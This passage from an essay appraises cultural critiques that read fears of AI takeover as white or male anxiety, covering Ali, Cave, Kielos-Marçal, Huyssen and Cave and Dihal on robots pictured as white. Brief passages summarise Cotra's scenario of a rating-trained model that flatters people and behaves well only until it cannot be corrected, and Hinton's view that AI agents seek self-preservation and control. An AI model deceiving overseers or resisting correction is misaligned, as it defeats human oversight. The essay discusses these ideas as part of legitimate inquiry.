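Ali's abstract describes the strategy as "perhaps merely rhetorical". He seems to mean that talk of such machines can help preserve white dominance even if nobody ever builds them. On this reading, warnings of an apocalypse cast a mostly white group of experts as humanity's saviours and distract everyone else from racism. In a stronger version, white people would actually use technology to become more than human and leave others behind. Ali also says that white crisis contributes to the transhumanist project but is not its only cause. He never identifies anyone who adopted the strategy, so the word seems to describe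 how such talk benefits white people, whether or not the speakers intend it.

Ali offers little textual evidence. He quotes scholars of religion, race and empire at length, but hardly quotes anyone who argues that AI might destroy humanity. One of his few examples is "Earth's Guardians", a 2017 feature in Wired magazine with a photograph of six white Europeans. He is broadly right about who takes part in these debates. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, 2,059 of 3,181 respondents said they were white and not Hispanic. But the racial make-up of a group doesn't show why its members hold their beliefs.

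Ali's historical parallels are much richer, but they fit hopes for AI better than fears of it. The writers Geraci studies look forward to superior machines, while people who worry about misalignment think such machines may kill everyone, including white people who hope to upload their minds. Ali could rightly reply that apocalyptic belief has always combined terror with the promise of paradise. Still, warning the public against superintelligence would be a strange way to pursue a strategy that depends on building it. The best defence of his reading is that the warnings justify giving control of the technology to the people who issue them. One could investigate this serious charge by looking at who gained money and authority from the warnings, but Ali doesn't.

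Ali claims that white crisis gives the project its urgency. If so, concern about AI should rise and fall with that crisis. This is hard to test because almost any date fits. Ali follows the geographer Alastair Bonnett, who finds predictions of the West's doom in the early twentieth century, the mid-twentieth century and today. In 1951, for example, Alan Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. One could call this a symptom of the mid-century crisis, but Turing gave Butler's *Erewhon* as the precedent.

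In a later and bolder essay, *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, Ali (2024) draws on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi party member who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on exceptions to the law. Schmitt also held that the main concepts of the modern state are theological concepts in secular form. Ali combines these ideas in the "God-spot", his term for a position above the law and at the top of a hierarchy of beings. His example is the powerful states that he says have blocked a treaty against autonomous weapons. He argues that whiteness has long tried to occupy the God-spot and is now trying to do so as AI. Other critics call AI a tool of white supremacy, but Ali proposes thinking of it "as white supremacy". He also gives the Crusades a larger part than before, treating them as a template for colonial conquest and for the present spread of surveillance and automated decisions.

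In Ali's essay the machine stands for the master, not for the slave as in the slave-revolt reading. He proposes that whiteness is moving into the machine, rather than that machines are taking over the subhuman position assigned to non-white people. An AI takeover would then extend white rule, and the people whom white people already dominate would have the most to fear. He ends with the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and suggests that the wretched of the earth would fight it. Ali therefore fears rule by machines himself, so his essay is weak support for the claim that the fear belongs to anxious white people.

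### Intelligence as a claim to rule

Ali also discusses "The Great White Robot God" (2019), an essay by the cultural theorist David Golumbia that connects white supremacy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In Ali's summary, talk about IQ links the two. Presumably the idea is that racists and AGI enthusiasts both see intelligence as a single quantity by which minds can be ranked. Golumbia also sees belief in AGI as messianic, especially among a group of militant atheists who he thinks overlap significantly with the alt-right. J. G. Michael, who interviewed him about the essay for the podcast Parallax Views, more cautiously describes a "possible intersection".

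An overlap between two groups is weak evidence that one group's beliefs caused the other's. Even if Golumbia is right about why some people long for AGI, his essay does little to explain why anyone would dread a takeover, since followers normally want their messiah to arrive.

Stephen Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) gives a better account of the dread of AI takeover. It begins with Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. Plato's pupil Aristotle defended the existing hierarchy by arguing that some people are naturally suited to rule and others to obey, according to their share of reason. Cave acknowledges that this view was far from dominant for most of the next two thousand years, when Christians valued piety above cleverness and kings claimed their thrones by inheritance or from God. It revived from the seventeenth century, partly because Europeans needed to justify taking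 other people's land. They argued that non-white people were not intelligent enough to govern themselves.

Psychologists later tried to support the ranking with intelligence tests. The US Army tested 1.75 million people during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless. By then, Cave writes, it had contributed to segregation and to much stricter immigration laws.

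Given this history, Cave finds it understandable that Western audiences expect intelligent machines to enslave them, and he notes that Wells had made the same connection with aliens. He thinks it also explains the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 observation that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. They had the most to lose because their claim to superior intelligence had justified their privileges. They must give up either their position to smarter machines or the ideology on which it rests. In the earlier essay *Intelligence*, Cave writes more bluntly that people who think the top places should go to the brainiest should expect bigger-brained robots to send them "to the bottom of the heap".

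Cave's textual evidence is good, because Aristotle and Brigham said these things in print, but his causal claim is a hypothesis. He assumes that the old uses of intelligence still shape beliefs today, and he cites studies of groups including American students and Dutch teachers in which people associated race with intelligence. So the ranking has not disappeared, but he cites no study of whether people who accept it are more afraid of AI. How loudly affluent white men talk about AI is also a bad measure of how much they worry about it, because they are loud on most subjects. They have also run many of the companies trying to build superintelligence, which would be odd if they had the most to lose from it.

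The argument also overlooks the difference between deserving to rule and being able to. Aristotle's claim was about who ought to rule. Someone who rejects it entirely, and thinks intelligence gives nobody a right to command, can still expect to lose to an opponent who plans better. Wells's narrator never suggests that the Martians have a right to England, only that they are winning. Cave's dilemma is real for people whose self-respect depends on being cleverer than others, but people without that kind of self-respect can also fear losing.

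### Parallels, audiences and stronger rivals

All these readings depend heavily on historical parallels, which are easy to find. Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863, when he was a sheep farmer in colonial New Zealand. The following month, British troops invaded the Waikato, the heartland of the Māori King movement. Butler's letter names Darwin but does not mention Māori, and without a diary entry or a remark to a friend, the timing is no evidence that he had colonial rule in mind. The connection Ali draws between the Crusades and machine learning has the same weakness, over a much longer period. The case is stronger where writers draw the parallel themselves, as Wells did and as some writers on AI risk do when they compare a takeover with conquest.

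Cave and Ali could reply that this standard is too high. People absorb assumptions from their surroundings without leaving written evidence, and they can believe that clever people should be in charge without having read Aristotle. I think the reply is right about how culture works, but it implies that people who most strongly believe that intelligence confers a right to rule, or who feel most threatened by losing racial status, should fear a takeover more than others who know as much about AI. Researchers could test this prediction with surveys and experiments, but not by collecting more parallels.

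The worry is also found outside the white West. In November 2023 the governments of China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and more than twenty other countries joined Britain in the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm from advanced AI and mentions problems of control. Governments sign declarations for many reasons, and Britain was the host, so Ali could say that a Western anxiety had spread with Western influence, and that may be partly true. But if Indian or Kenyan officials, who have no supremacy to lose, can pick up the concern from a document, white programmers can presumably also come to it without fearing a loss of supremacy.

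Cave makes the more limited claim that people outside the elite "might be less concerned" because others who claim to be superior already oppress them. They seem at least as likely to be more concerned, since people whose ancestors lost their land to a technologically superior power know that it can happen and have less reason to trust the newcomer's good intentions. An Indigenous writer who imagines an invasion is also unlikely to be mourning the loss of white rule. López-Ropero (2025), in *Revisiting 'The War of the Worlds' in Australian '(Re)conciliatory' Times*, finds echoes of Wells in *Terra Nullius* (2017), a novel by the Indigenous Australian (Noongar) writer Claire G. Coleman. Coleman lets readers assume that they are reading about British settlers and Aboriginal Australians, then reveals that the settlers come from another planet and that the "Natives" are the whole human race.

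Fear of a stronger rival does not need a racial source. The Tasmanians had good reasons to fear the British, none of which involved imperial guilt or a theory of intelligence. Critics can answer that they are only explaining why Western writers so readily assume that intelligence leads to domination. Most people don't expect the cleverest person they know to seize power. One reasonable explanation for the assumption is that Western culture used intelligence to justify domination for centuries.

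That is a much smaller claim than Ali's, and instrumental convergence offers an explicit alternative reason for the same step. To show that history explains the step, a critic would need to find people who accept this reasoning when the rival is an intelligent machine, reject it when the rival is something else, and differ from everyone else in their beliefs about race or the right to rule. Neither Ali nor Cave looks for such people.

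## Takeover read as male fear of losing dominance

Cave explains Kate Crawford's remark about affluent white men by pointing to their stake in being thought cleverer than everyone else. Other critics put more weight on gender. Some argue that powerful men dread a machine that would outrank them, much as they would dread a stronger man. Others argue that men imagine the machine as a woman they made and can't control. Another theory, about the people who build AI, is that men try to create minds because they can't give birth. These theories need different evidence, and a machine imagined as a rival man is very different from one imagined as a disobedient woman, but critics sometimes attribute all of this to patriarchy.

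### The machine as a rival

Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, made her remark in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She complained that warnings about superintelligence from Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and distracted people from the sexism and racism that developers were building into algorithms. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the biggest threat to affluent white men is perhaps "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that for people who already face marginalization or bias, "the threats are here."

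This claim is mostly about attention. A man who doesn't expect an algorithm to refuse him a loan can pay more attention to remote dangers, and he can worry about the machine without seeing himself in it.

In her New Statesman essay *Why men shouldn't control artificial intelligence*, Kielos-Marçal (2024) makes the bolder claim that the fear is projection. When Musk talks about his fear of AI, she writes, "he is talking about himself". She argues that male billionaires assume a superintelligent machine would do what they would do in its place, which is to conquer everything around it without thinking about the consequences. In what she calls the patriarchal imagination, every relationship is one of domination, so AI can only be a servant or a master. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun also accuse people who worry about AI of confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate, though they don't base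 this criticism on patriarchy.

Kielos-Marçal traces the confusion to a familiar story about human progress, in which an ape becomes a bearded man and sharpens a stick into a spear. People who believe technology began as a weapon will expect its latest form to be one too. She replies that archaeologists and anthropologists increasingly think women invented sharpened sticks to gather food, and that people later adapted them for hunting. She asks why men expect machine intelligence to resemble their own, when dolphins have sophisticated sonar and mimosa plants can learn. She also complains that politicians who prepare for the Terminator neglect the harm that existing systems do. She was writing about the AI of early 2024, so this last point needs rechecking as the systems change.

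One of Kielos-Marçal's own examples is a problem for her reading. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine given the task of making paper clips destroys civilization and covers the Earth with them. She concedes that the robots in current nightmares "are not motivated by desire or violence" and that they don't really intend to kill anyone. Like Russell's cancer-curing machine, the paper clip machine has no love of domination that anyone could have projected onto it.

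She could answer that they project something else, the habit of pursuing one goal and ignoring the harm it does to other people. This is the best version of the projection charge, but it has little to do with gender, since it fits a company at least as well as a man. Boing Boing's *Why does Elon Musk think that AI is going to kill us* (2018) attributes the fear to business leaders who are terrified that the corporations they claim to control actually control them. Document Journal's *The existential paranoia fueling Elon Musk’s fear of AI* (2018) blames Silicon Valley's exploitative business model. The book *Why We Fear AI* explains that a chief executive who makes less profit than investors expect loses the job, so even the people at the top can't choose to stop.

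Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, offers another explanation. He connects the awe and fear of AI with an older elite anxiety about democracy and social control, which he illustrates with H. G. Wells. Heffernan, in *Orga is not Mecha*, thinks people in the AI industry have unconsciously put autonomous machines in the place of their own responsibility for environmental and social damage, which they can't acknowledge. Musk is a man, a billionaire and an industrialist, so he fits all these theories, and studying him more closely wouldn't show which is right. That would require comparing men with women in similar positions.

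Most critics instead point out that the people who worry about an AI takeover are men. The New Statesman (2023) describes as "largely male" the world of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. MEL Magazine calls worry about a robot takeover "a distinctly male pastime", but its evidence is thin. Lydia Nicholas, a researcher at the British charity Nesta, says the only people she knows who are concerned about the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves without human help, are men. The magazine also suggests that more men worry because more men work in technology and like science fiction, which may well be a sufficient explanation.

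Another of its interviewees, the futures researcher Susan Cox-Smith, thinks the singularity excites these men because they have never experienced a loss of power and so assume their lives will go on as before. This is awkward for the lost-dominance reading, because it implies that men who are used to power feel too secure to fear a takeover, whereas Kielos-Marçal thinks they fear it because they are used to power. Each could be right about some men, but a critic who accepts both can explain whatever a powerful man feels about a takeover.

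Women also make these arguments. A New Yorker report (2024) on the people who want to speed AI up or stop it opens in the apartment of Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers about the risks. In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published one of the most detailed cases for expecting a takeover unless developers take specific precautions. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model by rewarding behaviour that people rate highly. People make mistakes, so the model sometimes scores better by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. It learns to aim at high ratings, or at something that high ratings lead to. Her argument does not require the model to want to be in charge, but like the weak AI in Bostrom's scenario, it behaves well only until people can no longer correct it.

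A feminist critic can reply that women grow up with patriarchal ideas too. Kielos-Marçal writes of a patriarchal imagination, not simply of men, so the examples of Cotra and Grace don't refute her. But if women can have this imagination as easily as men, the number of men in the debate isn't evidence for it. The critic would then have to show which step of Cotra's argument assumes domination, and it isn't obvious which one does.

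### The machine as a woman out of control

In *Frankenstein*, the creature asks Victor Frankenstein to make him a mate and promises to take her to the wilds of South America. Victor starts work on a remote Scottish island, but he begins to fear that she might be far more malignant than her mate or refuse to honour "a compact made before her creation". The two might hate each other, or she might leave him for a handsome human. His greatest fear is that they might have children, and that "a race of devils" might threaten humanity's existence. Victor tears her to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

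Victor has reasons to stop making the female creature that have nothing to do with her sex. The first creature has already murdered his brother, and its promise on behalf of a companion who doesn't exist yet is not worth much. This is the part of the novel closest to the modern argument about misalignment. The maker can't know what the new being will want, nothing binds it, it can multiply, and a mistake could be permanent. But Victor also worries that she might prefer human men, and he never considers making her infertile, though he is assembling her himself and ought to be able to. The critic Anne Mellor argues that he really fears a woman with a will and a sexuality of her own. That explains these details well, although prudence is enough to explain why he stops.

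The most famous of the female machines appears in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927). The rich own the film's city and live above ground, while workers toil below. Maria, whom the workers revere, preaches patience and reconciliation. The inventor Rotwang makes a robot in her likeness to sow chaos in society, according to *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*. The robot dances for the city's wealthy men, who "pant and pull their hair", in the words of the news site 404 Media, quoted in Belshaw's *The 'threat' of fictional and factual fembots*. The robot then incites the workers to wreck the machines, which floods their own homes. They burn it at the stake, and the flames reveal the metal underneath.

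In "The Vamp and the Machine", an essay from the early 1980s, the literary scholar Andreas Huyssen asks why the robot in *Metropolis* is a woman. Its inventor, Rotwang, first presents it as a replacement for human workers, which would not need to be female. Huyssen's answer is partly historical. Eighteenth-century craftsmen built both mechanical men and mechanical women, and the public admired them. When people began to see machines as a threat, writers increasingly imagined the artificial human as a woman. Men already thought of women as something natural and unruly that they had to master, so a fear of machines could merge with a fear of female sexuality. He argues that burning the robot removes both fears at once, so the film can end with workers and owners reconciled and the machines apparently harmless.

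This reading explains much about the robot's dance and its burning at the stake, which would be strange in a film only about industry. It works less well as an account of takeover, because the robot never escapes control. The robot deceives the city's ruler on the orders of Rotwang, who wants revenge on him. *Metropolis* better illustrates the fear of what powerful people will do with obedient machines than the fear of disobedient machines.

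Readers can at least check Huyssen's historical claim. Olimpia, the mechanical woman a student falls in love with in E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), supports it. But Shelley's creature, two years later, is male, as is Radius in *R.U.R.*, and Melville's automaton has little or no sexuality.

Later writers and film-makers created many female machines. *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a chapter of the book *Artificial Women*, describes Elizabeth Bellamy's comic story "Ely's Automatic Housemaid" (1899), in which a male genius builds a mechanical cook and a housemaid, Juliana, who dusts frantically and unnerves the family. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a research review, reports that several studies discuss fictional robots who start as a man's ideal woman and end by leaving or killing him, including Ava in *Ex Machina*, Samantha in *Her* and a robotic wife in a 1981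 Chinese story. Online, the "Shoggoth GF" memes depict a language model as a monstrous girlfriend. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* says the whole genre of machine rebellion reeks of "misplaced class anxiety and stale misogynistic fantasies".

But those studies chose their examples, and only eight of the 98 publications in the review were about art and media. Juliana also doesn't fit this reading well, because she doesn't want her freedom. She does exactly the job her maker gave her but takes it much too far, and the author who found this funny was a woman. Samantha leaves her lover without harming anybody.

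The larger problem with the theory that male fear of losing dominance lies behind these stories is that it can explain every possible machine, so no particular machine can count against it. If a machine is male, like the rival, critics can say that men fear a stronger man. If it is female, like the seducer, they can say that men fear women. If it has no sex, like the paper-clip maker, they can say that men have projected their ruthlessness onto it.

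A defender could reasonably say that patriarchy ranks men above one another as well as above women, so a man can lose his position to other men or to women. That answer should lead to predictions about when each fear appears. Machines that men build for sex or housework should be female and escape, and machines that men build for war or government should be male and conquer. Robot soldiers in films do tend to be male, but that may only be because human soldiers in films tend to be male too. Coding a large set of films for the machine's sex, its job and what it does to its maker would help test these predictions.

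### Making a mind instead of giving birth

In the 1920s the psychoanalyst Karen Horney suggested that men envy women's ability to bear children and work hard at creating other things to compensate. Later writers call this womb envy. The idea entered the history of AI through the mathematician James Lighthill, whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to assess the field. In his part of the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he mentioned the theory that creative work compensates men for being unable to give birth, and remarked that building robots would then be the ideal compensation. He noted that researchers had their robots play games, solve puzzles and stack bricks, as if they were children. He treated the theory as very uncertain, and he had a motive to make robot builders look silly, since he thought little of their work.

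John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in his review of Lighthill's survey that it ignored how AI researchers described their own work. They said they were studying intellectual mechanisms in general, apart from any application or human brains. Curiosity about how thinking works is an ordinary motive for both male and female scientists.

Feminist scholars have since found better evidence that men liken invention to having children. Mellor describes *Frankenstein* as a book about a man who tries to have a baby without a woman. In 1987 Carol Cohn, who had spent time among American nuclear strategists, wrote about the language of birth that surrounded the bomb. The physicists who built the first bombs spoke of hoping for a boy, meaning a bomb that worked, and fearing a girl. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among scientists who regarded the programs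 they wrote as living things. He found that these scientists often cast themselves as a fatherly god who creates life alone. The scientists did use these metaphors, but it is harder to know whether the metaphors reveal why they did the work, since people also speak of giving birth to novels and companies.

Womb envy is not the main feminist criticism of AI. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) returns to Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998), which brought a feminist theory of knowledge to the field. Adam's main objection was that designers treated what educated men like themselves knew as if everybody knew it. That objection doesn't depend on any theory about why men wanted to build the systems.

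The most systematic evidence about fictional AI's makers comes from films. In *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) started with 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020 and found AI in 142. They could identify 116 makers of AI in 86 of these films. The makers were 88 men, 10 male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, 9 companies led by men, 7 women and 2 female non-humans. So 8 per cent were female, compared with 22 per cent of real AI professionals. The first woman appeared in 1997, in an *Austin Powers* film, and one of the nine female makers was an emoji. Of the 38 makers whom the researchers coded as geniuses, 37 were male.

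Cave and colleagues also looked at why the makers created AI. In 19 cases a man fulfils his own desires by creating a human-like AI, which they connect with womb envy, citing Lighthill. They count nine men who replace someone they have lost, five who create an ideal lover and six who copy themselves. These add up to 20, perhaps because one man had two motives. The report describes the 19 cases as 22 per cent of the films in one place and 22 per cent of the male makers in another, and both figures are about right.

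Whether the figure counts makers or films, nearly four-fifths don't show the pattern, and the cases that do aren't much like childbirth. A man who copies himself probably wants to live longer, and one who builds a perfect girlfriend wants a partner. The clearest cases of parenthood would be men who replace a dead child, as the scientist does in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. More basically, the study is about who makes the machines and doesn't report how often the machines turn on people. With only nine female makers, it could hardly have shown whether men's creations rebel more than women's. It is strong evidence that popular films present AI as men's work. The researchers' main concern was that this may discourage women from entering the field.

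One of their case studies does involve a takeover. In *Transcendence* (2014), the scientist Evelyn Caster uploads the mind of her dying husband Will, a much more famous scientist. He becomes what Cave and colleagues call a "rampaging, dictatorial" AI, and she gives her life to shut him down. The machine in this film is a domineering man, but his wife must stop him, and a viewer doesn't need to be a man who fears for his position to find the story frightening.

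Even if womb envy drives some AI research, it explains hope better than fear. Parents generally expect their children to outlive them and are glad of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children* and looked forward to a future in which our artificial descendants surpass us. Someone who thinks of AI as a child has a reason to welcome being replaced. Mary Shelley had lost a baby daughter the year before she began *Frankenstein*, and the critic Ellen Moers reads the novel as a myth of birth that draws on a mother's fear and guilt. If Moers is right, the most influential story about a man who makes life without a woman is also about what women feel when they have children.

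### Hinton's maternal machines

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI maternal instincts. He was asking for an AI that would be neither a servant nor a master. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and "to get more control", an idea known as instrumental convergence.

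Hinton rejected dominance because he thinks people can't keep machines permanently subservient once the machines are more intelligent than they are, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He argued that the arrangement would last because most of these AI mothers would not want us to die, and so would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct. A machine that can rewrite its own goals has a reason to keep the ones it has, which is dangerous if the machine is misaligned but would make it safe if one of those goals is people's welfare.

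Hinton is hard to fit into Kielos-Marçal's reading of takeover fears as male fear of losing dominance. A man who wanted above all to stay dominant would be unlikely to propose a plan that makes him the baby and AI the mother. She could answer that Hinton has found a servant who obeys out of love, and his phrase about a baby's control gives that answer some support. Rogelberg, whose article begins by saying that Freud would like a word, describes his plan as giving AI "the qualities of traditional femininity."

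Other people in AI disagreed with Hinton for reasons that had less to do with psychoanalysis. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought he had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun agreed that AI needs built-in drives, but proposed submission to humans as well as empathy, which brings back the idea of AI as a servant that Hinton had given up on. Hinton himself admitted that he didn't know how to build a maternal instinct, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If developers could reliably make a machine care about people, they would already have solved most of misalignment, and it would matter much less whether they called the machine a mother.

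Feminist writers had questioned the idea of a maternal instinct long before Hinton appealed to it. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick argued that mothering is work that people learn by doing, and that men can do it too. She thought this work involved keeping a child alive, helping it grow and making it fit for the society it will live in. Hinton's machine would keep people alive, but it is much less clear that it would help them grow up, since they remain the babies in his analogy. *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, a 2023 essay in DAME, had already contrasted technology executives' awe at their chatbots with the abortion bans and rising maternal death rates that American women were facing. The same contrast can be drawn with praise for maternal instincts in machines.

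Men may also like the idea of a caring machine more than women do. Wadham College's *Would you be willing to have robots look after you* (2024) reports a study by Ekaterina Hertog and colleagues in which men were much more likely than women to support having a robot care for them at home when they were old or infirm. This finding is suggestive, but a robot that helps with washing and meals is very different from a superintelligent guardian.

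Hinton's analogy also overstates how much a baby controls. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets, and she constantly overrules it for its own good. A superintelligent mother that treated adults this way would have taken over, even if it was kind. The horror comedy *M3GAN*, which Electric Literature's *We Did Not Kill the Girlboss* discusses as a fantasy about women's labour, shows a more extreme version of this care. A female engineer builds a doll to look after her orphaned niece and tells it to protect the girl from harm. The devoted doll starts killing the people and animals that upset the girl.

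## Intelligent machines pictured as white

M3GAN looks like a white girl, and most famous robots in Western films look like white adults. In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal try to explain why. Their explanation matters for other readings of takeover stories because a machine pictured as a superior white person fits the fear of losing dominance much better than the fear of a slave revolt.

"The Whiteness of AI" uses "white" for the colour and "White" for the race, and cites evidence of both. Much of the later debate has been about whether robots' white plastic is evidence about race.

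### Robots, voices, stock images and films

Cave and Dihal draw their evidence from humanoid robots, chatbots and voice assistants, stock images, and films and television. The robots include Nao and Pepper, two commercial models with white plastic bodies, and Sophia, a talking robot that has a white woman's face and became a citizen of Saudi Arabia in 2017. They also quote Laurel Riek and Don Howard, who wrote in 2014 that the vast majority of lifelike robots are "Asian or Caucasian in their features". Because this statement groups Asian and white robots together, it is good evidence that engineers seldom build Black robots but weaker evidence that they mostly build white ones.

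Voice assistants have no skin, so the evidence for their whiteness is their dialect. The scholar Mark Marino argues that ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, was white in the sense that it wrote standard middle-class English. Cave and Dihal also repeat two stories from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*. In one, a developer on Apple's Siri team, which had worked on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". This story concerns whose speech Siri would understand, not how Siri would sound. In the other, more relevant story, a Black computer scientist deliberately gave his app a white-sounding voice instead of modelling it on himself, because he thought a Black voice would create friction.

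To study stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches on 13 April 2020, using the anonymous Tor browser so that their search histories and location would not affect the results. The search for "artificial intelligence" returned mostly brains, circuits and other abstractions. Two pictures showed human hands and two showed humanoid robots, and the hands and robots were all white, either in color or in race. In the search for "artificial intelligence robot", almost all the results showed white plastic or white features.

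In films, white actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*. White actors also voice HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Samantha in *Her*. The only Hispanic robot Cave and Dihal could find is Bender Rodríguez in the cartoon *Futurama*, and he has a white voice actor. They name the television series *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions to the pattern of white casting.

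Their method is qualitative, their image sample is tiny, and they chose the films themselves. They also never compare the machines with the people around them. HAL has a white actor's voice, but the astronauts he kills are white too. If nine in ten of the leading characters in a set of films were white, and nine in ten of the robots were too, the whiteness would not be specific to robots.

### Three explanations

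The simplest explanation is that white people make most of these images and treat whiteness as the normal way to be human. The film scholar Richard Dyer describes the attitude as "other people are raced, we are just people". A designer who thinks this way and sets out to make a humanlike robot will make it white without consciously choosing to.

Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the explanation, because the same industries have often imagined intelligent beings who aren't white. Around the end of the nineteenth century, when many Westerners feared a "Yellow Peril" from East Asia, writers gave alien invaders East Asian features. In 1934, the *Flash Gordon* comics introduced Ming the Merciless, an Orientalist caricature who rules the planet Mongo. Critics have attacked the later *Star Wars* films for aliens that resemble stereotypes of West Indians and Jews. Cave and Dihal argue that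 if white writers can picture aliens as non-white, the whiteness of AI is a choice that needs its own explanation.

This shows that white writers don't make every imaginary being white, but they may still portray anyone who belongs with "us" as white. Aliens come from somewhere else, so a writer who wants them to seem foreign borrows from foreigners. A robot's makers build it in a local laboratory to resemble themselves or their customers. Habit could therefore be enough to explain why the machines are white, even though it doesn't explain Ming.

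Cave and Dihal's second explanation is Feagin's white racial frame, with its ranking of white people above everyone else. People can absorb it from stories and pictures without holding any explicit theory of race. Cave and Dihal think three attributes of AI connect it with whiteness within this frame:

- Intelligence, which Europeans claimed for themselves when they justified colonial rule. The frame also treats white thought as universal and everyone else's as partial, so a machine with *general* intelligence seems whiter still.
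- Professional work, such as law and medicine, from which white people long excluded others. AI is supposed to be able to do these jobs.
- Power, because so many stories are about machines that conquer or outdo humanity.

Ming is a problem for this explanation too. He is clever, rules a planet with advanced weapons, and wants to conquer Earth. If white audiences reserved intelligence and power for white people, he should have been white. Cave and Dihal could reply that, within this frame, white audiences can imagine East Asians as cunning and cruel but not as truly superior, and Flash Gordon does keep beating Ming. But then the frame predicts white machines only when the machines are better than people, not whenever they are dangerous.

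As a third explanation, Cave and Dihal suggest that white machines let white people imagine a life of ease in which people of colour have disappeared, even as servants. People hope that AI will take over dull and dirty work, much of which working-class women of colour do now. Cave and Dihal cite Jennifer Rhee, who found that advertisements for household robots show white middle-class families at leisure and leave out the women who clean such families' homes.

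This fills an obvious gap, because the frame assigns servile work to people of colour and would otherwise lead one to expect Black robot servants. But the second and third explanations together cover white machines that command and white machines that obey, so hardly any white machine could be evidence against them. A Black machine could be evidence against them, and there is a famous example.

*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), a paper on synthetic voices, describes a robot called Rastus. The American company Westinghouse built it in the 1930s in the form of a Black workman and toured it performing dangerous and humiliating stunts to advertise its obedience. Rastus is a single example from the era of segregation, and tastes may have changed since, but it suggests that people who imagined obedient machines did not always erase people of colour.

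### Why the rebel slave is white

If the rebellious machine stands for an enslaved person, and American audiences associate slavery first with Black people, it is strange that the machine is usually white. *Blade Runner*, for example, calls its replicants slaves but casts white actors as their leaders. Cave and Dihal argue that white audiences can't imagine being surpassed by Black machines, only by "superlatives of themselves", such as a hyper-masculine Arnold Schwarzenegger or a hyper-feminine Alicia Vikander.

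An uprising plot needs a machine with a slave's position and a conqueror's abilities. The white racial frame associates the position with people of colour and the abilities with white people, so a film-maker has to choose which to match. Cave and Dihal argue that film-makers portray the machines as white to match their abilities, because the audience has to believe that the machines might be superior, or are at least worthy opponents.

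However, slaveholders easily imagined that Black people might overthrow them, and the slave-revolt reading depends on their having imagined it constantly. If that fear gave the plot its power, a Black rebel should be the most frightening kind.

Cave and Dihal can reply that being overthrown is different from being surpassed. Slaveholders feared the numbers and anger of the people they enslaved. Canning credited a slave with a man's strength and a child's intellect, and nobody in his position was afraid of being outthought. This reply supports their answer but considerably weakens the slave-revolt reading. If audiences fear the machine because it is better than they are, they fear a superiority that slaveholders did not attribute to slaves. The plot can still come from slavery even if most of the fear does not.

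There are also more ordinary explanations for Roy Batty's whiteness. Hollywood gave white actors most of the leading roles in 1982. Replicants have to pass for human among the people in the film. A white audience may have found it easier to pity a white rebel, and a studio might have hesitated to show a white policeman hunting down Black slaves.

Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations using the 142 films with AI that Cave and colleagues identified for their study of fictional AI makers. They would record each machine's apparent race, whether it serves, rebels or surpasses people, and the race of the leading human characters. If Cave and Dihal are right, the machines that surpass people should be white more often than the servants and the human leads. If film-makers are following habit, the machines should be white about as often as the other characters. Casting notes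 and studio letters would be better evidence, since they might give the film-makers' reasons.

Films from outside the West would help too. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), an Indian scientist builds a robot double of himself, which turns on him; Rajinikanth plays both. The robot is clearly a grander version of its maker, and it has nothing to do with whiteness. Perhaps people everywhere picture their successors as grander versions of themselves, in which case white audiences would picture white machines without ranking any race below their own.

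### Park's response and *Ex Machina*

Cave and Dihal asked for further work on their explanations, and the philosopher Shelley Park responded in *More than Skin Deep* (2021). She objects that they treat whiteness as uniform, when it varies with gender, class and the role a machine plays.

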